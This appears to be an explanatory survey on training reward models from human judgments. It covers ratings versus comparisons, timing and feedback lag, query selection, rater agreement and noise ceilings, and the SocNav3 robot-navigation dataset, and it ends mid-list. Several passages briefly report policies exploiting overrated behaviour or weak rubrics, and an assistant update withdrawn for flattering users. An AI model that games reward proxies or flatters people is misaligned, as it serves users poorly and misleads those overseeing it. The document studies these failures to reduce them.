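# Learning reward models from noisy, loosely defined human judgments, and testing whether they transfer

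## What it means to learn a reward from human judgments alone

A reward model is a learned function that assigns an AI system's behaviour a numerical score, meant to predict how a person would judge that behaviour. Developers build reward models when they want a system to have a quality they cannot write down a definition for, such as helpfulness, good writing or considerate movement around people. The method took its modern form in 2017 and has since become a standard part of training chat assistants. Robotics researchers also use it.

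DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team, in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), used the example of asking someone "to set a cup down near you". Anyone watching can tell whether it went well, but a programmer would struggle to write a test for it, because people phrase the request in many ways and there are many ways to carry it out or to fail. The test should ignore the colour of the cup, and it has to define "near". A limit of 30 centimetres would pass a cup teetering on the edge of the table and fail one within easy reach on a wide desk.

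The team also wrote tests for agents that follow instructions in a simulated 3D house. It scripted six simple tasks, such as counting objects or putting one object next to another, and trained some agents on the scripted rewards. Those agents did well on the scripted tasks, but human raters scored them poorly on 162 scenarios drawn from real interactions with people. On the same scenarios, agents trained on a reward model did significantly better than agents that had only imitated people.

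### How the training works

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called the policy, by trial and error. The policy acts and receives a number, the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-reward behaviour more frequent. The policy can be, for example, the language model that writes a chat assistant's answers or the network that turns a robot's camera images into movements.

For a chess program, the reward can come straight from the rules, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. For the cup, somebody has to supply it. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calls this step reward specification and observes that many researchers never have to do it, because they work on established benchmarks that include reward functions. A person could in principle score every attempt, but a policy may need thousands of hours of attempts. In reinforcement learning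 from human feedback (RLHF), developers therefore collect a modest number of human judgments, fit a reward model to them, and use it to score the rest.

The modern procedure goes back to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Others had learned rewards from human preferences before, mostly in small problems with hand-picked features; the 2017 work scaled the idea up to deep neural networks. Three processes run side by side:

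1. The policy acts in its environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the total reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The program picks pairs of short clips from this behaviour and shows them to a person, who says which clip is better, calls them equally good, or declines to compare them.
3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit the comparisons gathered so far, on the assumption (the Bradley-Terry model) that a clip with a higher score is more likely to win.

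Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared clips lasting one to two seconds, typically taking three to five seconds per comparison. On eight simulated robotics tasks, policies trained from 700 comparisons per task, without access to the true reward, performed nearly as well as policies trained on it. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, which took 5,500 comparisons each. Human feedback beat conventional training in the driving game Enduro, where raters gave credit for any progress towards passing a car. In Qbert, the policy never cleared the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human raters comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

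Christiano and colleagues took care to make human judgments the learner's only guidance. In the standard versions of these tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over, and the learner can infer from that alone that falling is bad, so they removed these endings. They also removed the penalty for large torques from the robots' true reward, because a person watching a video cannot see torque. Any reward model of this kind has the same limit, because a quality that raters cannot perceive can affect their judgments only through something else that they can see.

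With language models, the steps run in sequence. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes them for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. The developers fine-tuned a language model, trained a reward model on human feedback, and then trained the language model against the reward model's scores. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the reward model, itself a language model, has to give that response the higher score. The final training step usually includes a penalty on the policy for drifting away from the model it started as. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes this penalty as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ. The policy therefore benefits from a higher score only if the gain outweighs the penalty. Developers can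 also repeat the cycle by collecting new judgments on the updated policy's answers and refitting the reward model.

### Three kinds of target

Everything described so far would work equally well for teaching a machine chess, and Christiano and colleagues used games with a known score. The conclusions we can draw from a reward model depend on the kind of target the judgments are meant to measure.

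Some targets have a formal test. For example, the rules of chess determine who has won, and a program can apply them with very little computation. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) calls a task verifiable when correctness can be checked against a definitive ground truth, as with the final answer to a mathematical problem.

Other targets are well defined but hard to check. For example, whether software meets a written specification is a matter of fact, but tests check only a sample of its behaviour. Xiaomi's technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) acknowledges that tests may miss required behaviour or reject valid solutions. To find such cases, a coding agent attempted each task four times, and a second agent compared the solutions with the specification and flagged passes that looked wrong and failures that looked right. The second agent can also make mistakes, but a more careful reading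 of the specification could reveal them, because the specification determines which solutions are correct.

An undefined target is a quality that people can judge but that has no formal test of correctness, so their judgments are the only evidence of what it means. In *MiMo-V2.6*, the developers score a copy of a given web page mainly by its similarity to the original, for instance pixel by pixel. When the task is to design an attractive page, they can check that the page runs and that its layout is coherent, but fixed rules do not determine whether it looks good.

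Current papers mostly sort tasks into verifiable and non-verifiable, but the second category is too broad. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, puts both commonsense reasoning and ethical deliberation in it. Many commonsense questions have a factual answer that someone could find, so human judgment is an easier substitute for checking it. When people judge whether prose is good, there is no separate answer to check.

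### What follows when there is no test

When a reward model is trained on human judgments alone, the only way to check a label is to collect more judgments. If a label records who won a chess game, someone can check it by replaying the moves, and if it records whether a program meets its specification, someone can examine the code further. But if it records that a rater found one condolence letter warmer than another, one can only ask the rater again, now or next week, or ask other people.

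Labels can be wrong even when the target has no definition beyond what people say. Raters misread a clip, press the wrong key, or take back a verdict after noticing something they had missed. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such mistakes in their model by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. But there is no independent record to show which labels are mistaken.

The meaning of "accuracy" therefore depends on the target. On a chess-like target, a reward model with 75% accuracy is right about three cases in four. With an undefined target, the same figure means that the model ranks three pairs in four as the recorded rater did. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) defines its domains as ones where nobody can validate quality against ground truth, yet it calls the recorded preference "ground truth".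 This shorthand is common and mostly harmless, but it hides the fact that a model is marked correct for reproducing a rater's mistake and wrong for avoiding it.

Judging the trained policy raises the same problem. Christiano and colleagues could measure success in points when they knew the true reward. Otherwise, they had to ask a person to judge the behavior and show the videos. Their best-known demonstration relied on such judgment. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in less than an hour. The researchers made the comparisons themselves, and the evidence that the robot does a backflip is that it looks like one. That is enough for a backflip, but such evidence is much weaker for "helpful" or "considerate", where people differ more and notice less.

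### What people judge, when, and about what

Human judgments come in two basic forms, ratings and comparisons. In a rating, a person judges one piece of behaviour, on a scale or simply as good or bad. In a comparison, they choose the better of two pieces. The two forms can carry different information, since a rater may prefer one of two answers and think both of them poor.

Judgments also depend on when they are made. A momentary judgment comes during or just after the behaviour, before anyone knows the consequences. A considered judgment comes later, with knowledge of the consequences or after reflection. Someone may like a confident piece of advice on Monday and regret it by Friday, and neither judgment is a labelling error. The DeepMind team saw a related danger in its own data, in which raters marked moments of progress or regress in recorded episodes. These marks may favour what is easy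 to judge locally. An agent trained on them could then avoid a step that raters often mark as a setback, even where that step is the only way to the goal. Chat assistants have a version of this problem too, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when it withdrew an overly flattering update of GPT-4o.

Every judgment also has a context: the task and topic, the judges, their language, the environment, and the policy whose behaviour they see. Transfer is the predictive or training value that a reward model keeps in a context absent from its training data. The policy changes during training even if the rest of the context stays the same. Christiano and colleagues tested reward models trained only on comparisons from the beginning of training. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced endless rallies. A program with access to the true score had supplied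 the labels, so careless raters cannot explain the failure. The reward model had learned from the behaviour of an early policy and then had to score the behaviour of a stronger one. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls such reward models "local", meaning that their scores are useful only near the current policy and further training requires further annotation.

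The value of a reward model for an undefined target therefore depends on whether its scores follow what the raters meant or only what they recorded, and on whether the scores still follow what the raters meant when the task, the people or the policy changes. High accuracy on new pairs from the same raters and the same policy is only partial evidence on the first question and almost no evidence on the second.

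### Where developers use learned rewards in 2026

Developers now use learned rewards alongside automatic checks, often in training the same model. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), on a model that handles images and text, describes using strict checks where there is a known answer, and learned preference models plus some fixed constraints for open-ended writing. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used during reinforcement learning, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, for an earlier generation of its models, lists human-preference data.

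The form of the reward model is changing. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it drops the conventional reward model, which needs extensive human annotation to produce a single number, and uses the policy itself as the judge, guided by a rubric (a written list of criteria). DeepSeek reports better performance with only a small set of human annotations. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) describes the shift as general and warns that a policy can exploit a badly written rubric, as it can any other proxy for what people want. Such systems use fewer human judgments, so each one has more influence.

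Fitted reward models are still useful when there is a rubric. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) studies how agents that operate a computer can put things right after causing harm. People and a language model can apply the same rubric to a recovery plan but weigh the criteria differently depending on the situation, so the project trained a reward model on human comparisons to learn how people weigh them.

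Embodied work still follows a recognisable version of the 2017 recipe. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a person compares pairs of clips and now also notes the reasons, and the learned reward is combined with an ordinary task reward to train the policy. *CLIFT* (2026), a project on humanoid robots, uses only 100 human comparisons. A vision-language model proposes candidate rewards for the recorded attempts, the human preferences are used to select among them, and the selected rewards train one reward model for all the tasks. The project shares the model because this spreads the effort of collecting human judgments across tasks, and because notions such as grasp quality, smoothness and safety should carry over between them. Sharing certainly saves effort, but the 100 comparisons can test whether the smooth movement people want in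 one task is also what they want in another only for the tasks they cover.

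## Choosing what to ask raters, and when

Developers who can collect only 100 human comparisons, as in CLIFT, have to design their questions carefully, because later stages of training cannot recover information that the questions left out. They choose the form of the answer, when the rater gives it, the instructions, and the behaviour that the rater sees.

### Rating one item or comparing two

A rating requires watching or reading only one item, and it records how good that item is. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), which covers six kinds of feedback, uses whole-number ratings from 1 to 10. People use such scales differently. One rater may give a 7 where another gives a 5, so their average reflects the raters' habits as well as the quality of the behaviour. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated recorded attempts at a simulated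 task, and they often gave different ratings to attempts with comparable true scores. Policies trained on their ratings did only slightly worse than policies trained on simulated ratings, so a learner can tolerate some inconsistency. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) uses only "good" and "bad", on the grounds that a finer score requires the rater to understand the task well and quantify performance objectively.

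Raters who compare items don't need a shared scale. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps by having the same 15 experts both rate and compare the same 150 Chinese paintings. Five experts judged each category of painting on five dimensions, such as composition and brush technique. The researchers turned each expert's answers into a ranking and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and the gap tended to be larger on more subjective dimensions such as artistic conception. The experts gave 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings, but comparisons kept their advantage when the researchers equalised the number of judgments.

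In the same experiment, the experts compared landscapes only with landscapes and figure paintings only with figure paintings, so the comparisons could not show whether the best landscape was as good as the best figure painting. Zhao and colleagues therefore used paintings on which the experts' ratings agreed closely as fixed points on the 1–5 scale, while the comparisons determined the order. Two statistical methods then produced nearly identical scores, with an average difference of 0.157 points, compared with 0.282 without the fixed points.

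The evidence is mixed on whether comparisons are as quick as people often assume. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight participants were not significantly faster at comparing than at rating, which took them about ten seconds per item. They spent much of that time reading the captions, and comparing two captions, like comparing two long reports, roughly doubles the reading.

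A plain comparison also doesn't record how much better the winner was. Suppose one version of an assistant corrects a serious factual error on one prompt, and another version slightly improves the style on a different prompt. Each wins one comparison, so they tie. Whitfill (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, proves that no algorithm using only such comparisons can systematically recover the model that people prefer overall. Whitfill therefore collected 25,000 judgments of how much money a response is worth to people. On benchmarks such as Arena-Hard, models fine-tuned with these judgments beat models fine-tuned on comparisons alone.

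An easier way to record strength is a graded comparison, with options from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used one to study how assistants should draw on what they remember about a user. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same side in 73.9% of the cases they had first called "much better" and 58.6% of those they had called "slightly better". The test covered only 75 comparisons, but the gap was large enough that the researchers dropped the "slightly better" cases from the data they used to test models. The grade is therefore some evidence of how reliable the label is, as well as how large the difference is.

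### Judging a whole group at once

Raters can also rank several items. A ranking of five items implies ten pairwise comparisons, although the rater's mood and mistakes on that occasion affect all ten.

In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested a related format with ten people experienced in reinforcement learning. The program clustered short clips of a one-legged simulated robot by similarity and displayed the clusters on a circular chart. Participants picked two groups of clips and said which group came closer to the desired behaviour. In 21 minutes, they produced on average 86.7% more preferences than in the same time with ordinary pairs, and the error rate was 10.8%, compared with 12.8% for pairs.

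The 86.7% needs careful interpretation because the program generates several preferences from each decision. If someone prefers one group of eight clips to another group of eight, the program draws eight pairs and labels them all the same way. When Kompatscher and colleagues tried drawing every possible pair (64 in this example), training often got stuck on mediocre policies. In simulations with the number of preferences held equal, groups suggested by the program led to worse policies than ordinary pairs did, while groups chosen by a simulated user who could see the whole range of behaviour led to better ones. So the gain comes partly from the number of preferences and partly from letting people choose useful contrasts. Participants had to concentrate harder, and several found ordinary pairs easier. The format also depends on clips that people can understand at a glance, and its designers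 recommend showing fewer than 200 per round. They doubt that it would scale to language models.

### When two episodes have too little in common

Comparisons work best when the two items are attempts at the same thing. A language model can produce such a pair by answering one prompt twice, but an embodied agent rarely faces the same situation again. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, each five-minute interaction had its own room layout, conversation and tasks, and the DeepMind team found two such interactions hard to compare. Trying to start both from identical conditions helps only a little, because robot laboratories are difficult to reset exactly and long interactions diverge even from the same start.

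The team therefore had raters browse a recording and click on moments when the agent moved towards its goal or away from it, such as when it picked up the right object or dropped it. Raters made about 14 marks per episode and more than five million in all. The program treats each mark as a comparison between earlier and later points in the same episode, so nobody has to compare two different interactions. The marks do not record how large each change was, so dropping the object and briefly facing the wrong way each count as one negative mark. Unmarked stretches are also ambiguous, because the rater may have seen nothing notable or may have missed something.

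Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, collected much denser ratings. Their raters moved through a video of a robot arm and drew a curve showing how close it was to completing its task, with a band at the top for "done". One person could label hundreds of frames a minute this way. Raters agreed well on which frames in an episode were better, but their curves often differed in overall height. The researchers therefore trained the reward model on the order of frames within each episode and on whether each frame counted as success.

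Sketching suits tasks such as stacking blocks, where progress is visible in a still frame. It does not work for walking, which is cyclic, so no part of a stride is closer to completion than the rest. Cabi and colleagues also rule out tasks where varying speed matters. That excludes much of what people mean by considerate movement, since a robot that slows down near a person may pass through the same positions as one that does not.

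### During the behaviour, just after it, or at the end

Live feedback arrives late. In *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback* (2017), people responded to a robot controller after about 20 time steps, or 660 milliseconds. A person who sees a robot arm knock over a cup may not press "bad" until the arm is pulling back. If the program assigns the label to the moment of the button press, it penalises the arm for pulling back.

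The simplest correction is to shift every label back by a fixed time. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) gives the usual delay as 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. On a robot that acts ten times a second, like Cabi and colleagues', that is two to eight actions. The 2017 method combines a fixed shift with eligibility traces, fading records of recent actions, so that a label also affects somewhat older actions with less weight. The trainer can choose between traces that fade at different speeds.

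A fixed shift cannot be right every time, because the lag varies with the rater's concentration and the complexity of the scene. *DQN-TAMER* models the delay as a probability distribution instead. In its experiments, existing algorithms that treated feedback as immediate could perform worse with feedback than without it. The proposed algorithm still learned when the actual delays followed a different distribution from the assumed one.

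*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes two ways a program can use a distribution over the actions a label might refer to. Suppose a person says "good" and each of the last ten actions is equally likely to have prompted it. The program can predict the feedback for each action, multiply each prediction by one tenth, and fit the sum to the label. Or it can take a single action, add up all the labels that might refer to it, each weighted by the probability that it does, and fit the prediction for that action to the total. Either way, the label is spread over several actions, and the program needs more feedback to determine which one the person meant.

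Judging a recording largely removes the lag, because raters can pause and go back. Christiano and colleagues showed raters clips of one or two seconds, so the timing of each label was uncertain only within that short stretch. The DeepMind raters also worked from video. But a rater who watches later may know less about what the person in the recording wanted, and has to infer it from the dialogue.

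A single verdict on a whole episode makes it much harder to work out which actions deserve praise or blame, a problem called credit assignment. An episode on Cabi and colleagues' robot lasts 20 seconds and contains 200 steps. If the only label is "failed", the reward model has to learn from many other episodes which of those steps mattered. But a rater who judges the whole episode can take into account an early step that looked like a mistake and turned out to be necessary. Raters who mark individual moments may penalise such a step, as the DeepMind team warned. Neither kind of rater has yet seen consequences that appear days later, so those require a separate round of judgments.

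### Leaving quality to intuition or writing criteria

Raters also need to know what "better" means, but the instructions can let them decide. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants chose the answer they would prefer to receive and were deliberately not told that more personal answers were better. If the instructions had included this, the data could not have shown when people find personalisation unwelcome. The drawback is that nobody knows why a participant made a given choice. One participant may have preferred an answer for its tact and another for its brevity, but both choices get the same kind of label.

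At the opposite extreme, the instructions can specify almost exactly how to judge. Kompatscher and colleagues told their participants that the robot's centre should move to the right, that moving left was worse than staying still, and that height should break near-ties. These rules leave little room for disagreement, and the researchers could count errors because the simulator had a true reward for the task. But anyone who can write such complete instructions could probably write the reward function too. When the target is undefined, written criteria cover only part of what people care about.

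Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, provide the most direct evidence on how criteria affect expert judgment. For each of 30 realistic legal tasks, they varied the prompt to have a language model write documents at three levels of quality. Practising lawyers scored documents against detailed rubrics that other legal experts had written for each task, and also compared documents in pairs. The comparisons recovered the intended order far better. Their rank correlation with that order averaged 0.908, versus 0.150 for the rubric scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Comparing also took less than half as long as scoring with rubrics.

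These averages make individual answers look more reliable than they are. On a measure of how often the document meant to be better came out ahead, single judgments scored 0.669 for comparisons and 0.542 for rubrics, where guessing would give about 0.5. The experiment also changed two things at once, since the lawyers scored single documents with criteria and compared pairs without them. It therefore does not show how well lawyers would compare pairs if they had criteria. The intended order is the one the prompts were designed to produce. An experienced lawyer found the variation realistic, but the rubrics may have captured real merits that did not follow that order.

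Rubrics can make raters agree more by narrowing their attention to the same few things. This agreement does not show that the raters are tracking quality, because, as Yang and colleagues note, people can also converge on surface features. A rater's overall impression may influence the score for each criterion, so that a ten-item rubric yields far fewer than ten independent judgments. A rubric also misses any merit its writer did not think of. However, it documents a reason for each score, and other people can inspect and dispute its criteria.

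With open instructions, the reward model learns whatever mixture of qualities this group of raters happened to weigh, while with a rubric it learns the rubric writer's list as the raters applied it. Zhao and colleagues combined the two approaches by asking experts to judge four named dimensions and, separately, overall quality. This seems sensible for most undefined targets, because it keeps the overall judgment in the data and gives some indication of what lies behind it. Small differences in wording also matter. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2023) cites earlier listening tests in which the phrasing of the question alone affected the scores.

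### Choosing the behaviour to show

Even a good question yields little information if the answer is obvious. Kompatscher and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to walk, which mostly falls over early in training. If the rater only says that standing is better than lying on the ground, the robot learns to stand still. The rater also has to compare less obvious pairs, such as crawling forward and lying still.

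A common method is to train several reward models on the same data and show people the behaviour on which the models disagree most. However, this can only select from behaviour that the policy has already produced. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, get round the limit by inventing behaviour. They first train a model of how the environment responds to actions. The program then uses it to construct imaginary episodes, the user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the program refits the reward model and repeats. It looks for four kinds of episode:

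- behaviour on which the reward models disagree, because a label there is likely to change their predictions;
- behaviour with the highest predicted reward, because some of it may be bad behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores highly;
- behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, because ordinary data contain few examples of serious failure;
- behaviour unlike anything labelled so far, because early in training the reward models may agree with one another and all be wrong.

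For each kind, the program searches for the episode τ that maximises J(τ) + λ log p(τ). J measures how strongly the episode has the desired property, for example how much the reward models disagree about it. p is the episode's probability under the model of the environment. A large λ keeps the episode realistic, while with λ at zero the program may construct episodes that could never happen.

In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It started in the corner far from the trap during training and in the corner near it during testing. Reward models trained only on real behaviour had almost no data on the trap, and 75% of the agents' attempts ended in it. With invented episodes, the reward model correctly classified every unsafe position, and the agent never entered one. The high-reward episodes also exposed an error that the user's labels then corrected: the early reward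 model treated going up and to the right as always good, even past the goal.

No single kind of episode was best in every task. In the trap task, the disagreement queries were the only ones whose removal hurt performance. In a car-racing game, removing the low-reward queries hurt most, because cars in the ordinary data rarely left the road. The best amount of realism also varied. The trap task needed λ at zero, while car racing worked best with fully realistic episodes. When the trap-task agent started its tests in the same corner as in training, real behaviour worked at least as well as invented behaviour. In car racing, invented episodes did better even though training and test conditions were identical, mostly because real driving gave too little variety and too few examples of unsafe states.

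The users in all these experiments were programs with access to the true reward, so they could label strange episodes as easily as familiar ones, which people cannot do. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that unrealistic episodes can be difficult to interpret. When the target is undefined, people may also be unsure about the same cases on which reward models disagree. When people repeated comparisons three days later, they most often changed their answers on those they had first called "slightly better". A program that selects cases only for disagreement could therefore use many of its queries to collect the least reliable labels.

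The evidence that high-reward queries work with real people is stronger. Cabi and colleagues used a version of them on physical robots. When a trained policy exploited behaviour that the reward model overrated, a person sketched rewards for some of those episodes and the researchers retrained the reward model. They typically needed two or three rounds per task.

More recent work also lets the program choose the format of the feedback. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) considers a household robot that has to learn which side effects people mind, such as breaking a vase. The robot groups similar situations and asks more often about groups where feedback has revealed errors in its predictions. It then decides whether to request approval, a correction, a choice between two actions, a demonstration or something else. It favors formats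 that have been informative, take little effort and are likely to get an answer, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. The method reduced the feedback needed in simulation, but it assumes that answers are immediate and accurate. The evidence on reaction lag and repeated judgments suggests that neither assumption holds for live human feedback.

### Ratings depend on what else people have seen

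The choice of items affects the answers in another way, because people tend to spread their ratings over the whole scale whatever they are rating. Cooper and Yamagishi call this range-equalising bias and measured it with synthetic speech. They started from an existing test in which 304 listeners had rated samples from 187 systems, including some natural speech, on a five-point scale. They ran four new tests with the 93, 46, 23 and 11 highest-ranked systems. Each of the 200 new listeners took part in only one test, so nobody carried over a standard from another.

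When listeners heard only the top 11 systems, they gave many samples the lowest rating, which no sample from those systems had received in the original test. One system's average fell by 1.28 points, and the largest drop in each of the other tests was between 0.89 and 1.11. Part of this decline may be due to chance, since a system can get into a top group through a lucky first score. Cooper and Yamagishi suspect that the original rank of the system with the largest drop was unreliable. Listeners also kept some sense of absolute quality, and high ratings remained more common than low ones.

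Among the 11 best systems, the narrower test found significant differences in 25 of the 55 possible pairs, while the original test had found them in only two. When all the systems were good, listeners noticed differences they had passed over when the range of quality was wider.

Ratings from different stages of training are therefore not on the same scale. As the policy improves, raters see better behaviour and may give a 3 to something they would have given a 4 a month earlier. If developers pool ratings from different stages, the reward model learns to score the newer behaviour no higher than the old, or even lower. Repeating a few fixed reference items in every session helps, but Cooper and Yamagishi cite an experiment in which scores shifted with the surrounding samples even though the reference items stayed the same. It is safer to have raters compare old and new behaviour directly in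 each round.

| Format | What it records | Suitable use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Level of one item | Finding out whether behaviour is acceptable at all | Scale varies with the rater and the other items |
| Comparison | Which of two is better | Short answers or clips from the same starting point | No level or strength; long, dissimilar episodes |
| Graded comparison | Which is better, and roughly by how much | Text where some differences matter much more than others | Small differences are unstable |
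| Group ranking or comparison | Many preferences from one decision | Short clips that people can scan together | Mental effort; the preferences are not independent |
| Reward sketch | Progress at every moment | Manipulation tasks with visible progress | Cyclic movement and tasks where speed matters |
| Marked moments | Notable gains and setbacks | Long interactions that differ from one another | No sizes; necessary detours can look like setbacks |

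## Separating rater error from real disagreement

Whatever format developers choose, two people who judge the same pair will often give different answers. Sometimes one of them misread the text or chose almost at random, and would answer differently on a second look. Collecting more labels reduces the effect of this rater error. In other cases, the two people want different things, and each would repeat their answer next week. More labels cannot resolve that disagreement, but they give a more precise estimate of how many people are on each side.

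### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports 72.6% agreement among the labellers who produced its training data and 77.3% among a second group, who came from the same vendors but took no screening test. Researchers can measure one person's self-agreement in the same way, by having that person judge the same items twice.

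A percentage can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Two people who each answer "safe" at random 80% of the time will agree on 68% of items without reading any of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two raters agree 73% of the time, kappa is 0.46 when each chooses both answers equally often, but only 0.16 when each chooses one of the answers, the same one for both raters, 80% of the time. For ratings on a scale, researchers often add quadratic weights, so that a two-step disagreement counts four times as much as a one-step disagreement.

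### The highest score a model could reach

Agreement between raters limits how well any model can predict their labels. Suppose that every pair has one true answer and that each rater independently reports it with probability q. Two raters agree when they are both right or both wrong, which happens with probability q² + (1−q)². If they agree 73% of the time, close to the InstructGPT figure, then q is about 0.84. A model that always found the true answer would therefore match a rater's label about 84% of the time, and this is the noise ceiling, the highest rate any model could reach.

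A reward model matches a label when the model and the rater are both right or both wrong. If the rater is right 84% of the time and the model matches 70% of the labels, then the model's probability a of finding the true answer satisfies 0.84a + 0.16(1−a) = 0.70, so a is about 0.79. The model is therefore more accurate than its 70% match rate suggests. This calculation assumes that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the rater's. But a reward model learns from raters and may have picked up their mistakes, such as favoring long answers, in which case 79% is too high.

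The calculation also assumes that all pairs are equally hard, which is rarely true. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. In an extreme case, raters might always agree on 46% of pairs and choose at random on the rest. Overall agreement and the ceiling would then both be 73%, because random choices can't be predicted better than chance. Agreement of 73% therefore puts the ceiling between 73% and 84%, depending on how difficulty varies.

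### Why repeated questions are necessary

The same 73% can arise when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose that on every pair, 84% of people consistently prefer one answer and 16% the other. Two people picked at random then agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73. A model that predicts the same preference for everyone still cannot exceed 84% accuracy, but the remaining 16% now comes from people who prefer the other answer. A model that also received the rater's identity could in principle reach 100%.

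Adding raters does not reveal whether they disagree because of error or because they hold different views. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the majority answer of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Independent errors would raise it to about 78%, but so would a minority of the corresponding size that consistently disagreed, because drawing three people from a divided population follows the same arithmetic as drawing three error-prone answers.

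Asking the same person again separates rater error from real disagreement. If all the variation is error, a person's second answer matches their first only as often as another rater's would, which is 73% of the time. If it is all disagreement, self-agreement is close to 100%. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves a general version. When the two answers are coded as +1 and −1, the rate at which different people disagree, minus the rate at which people contradict themselves, equals half the variance between people in their average answers.

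For example, if different raters disagree on 27% of pairs and individual raters contradict themselves on 15%, the gap is 12 points, so about 44% of the observed disagreement (12 of 27) is persistent. The table compares this case with the two extremes, assuming all pairs are equally hard.

| Source of variation | Agreement between raters | Self-agreement | Ceiling with one answer for everyone | Ceiling if the model knows the rater |
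|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error only | 73% | 73% | 84% | 84% |
| Both | 73% | 85% | 84% | 92% |
| Disagreement only | 73% | 100% | 84% | 100% |

Few preference datasets include the repeated judgments that this calculation needs. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* does include them, and its participants gave the same judgment both times in 68.0% of repeats overall. With only 75 repeats, that figure could be off by about ten points either way by chance, and it counts a change from "A is better" to "about the same" as inconsistent. Participants also judged answers based on their own queries and memories, so nobody else could serve as a second rater, and the gap between self-agreement and agreement with other raters can't be calculated.

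People can also be much more consistent with themselves than with others. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. Each annotator's ratings were highly stable, but ratings of similarity in meaning correlated at only 0.445 between annotators. These are judgments of similarity rather than preference, but they show why low agreement between people is poor evidence of carelessness.

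Repeating a question can make raters look more reliable than they are. Someone who remembers the first answer may give it again, and someone who always clicks the left-hand option looks perfectly consistent unless the order changes. Repeats also cannot show that people understand the question differently, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both can answer consistently, and their disagreement will look like a difference in values when it arises partly because the question is unclear.

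### SocNav3: rating how a robot moves around people

*Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* (Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues, 2025) shows how these problems arise in practice. It presents SocNav3, a dataset for learning to score how well a robot moves around people. The team gathered 4,427 recordings of robots travelling to a goal in indoor spaces, 182 of them real and the rest simulated, and made further versions by removing walls. Simulation let them include dangerous movements that would be unethical to stage with real people.

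Raters watched a video of a whole trajectory with a randomly generated description of the robot's task, then rated the trajectory on a slider from "extremely bad" (0) to "extremely good" (1), with "fair" in the middle. The same path can be good or bad depending on the robot's task. People may accept a robot passing close to them at speed if it is looking for a fire extinguisher, but object if it is carrying a deadly virus.

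In total, 49 people scored 6,481 trajectories. Each survey contained 15 control questions that were the same for everyone, and five of them appeared twice. The researchers first dropped the 15 people who had not answered all the control questions. They screened the other 34 in two steps, using kappa with quadratic weights:

1. They selected the raters whose repeated answers had a kappa above 0.4, and averaged those raters' scores on each control question.
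2. They discarded anyone whose self-agreement was below 0.1, or whose agreement with these averages was below 0.2.

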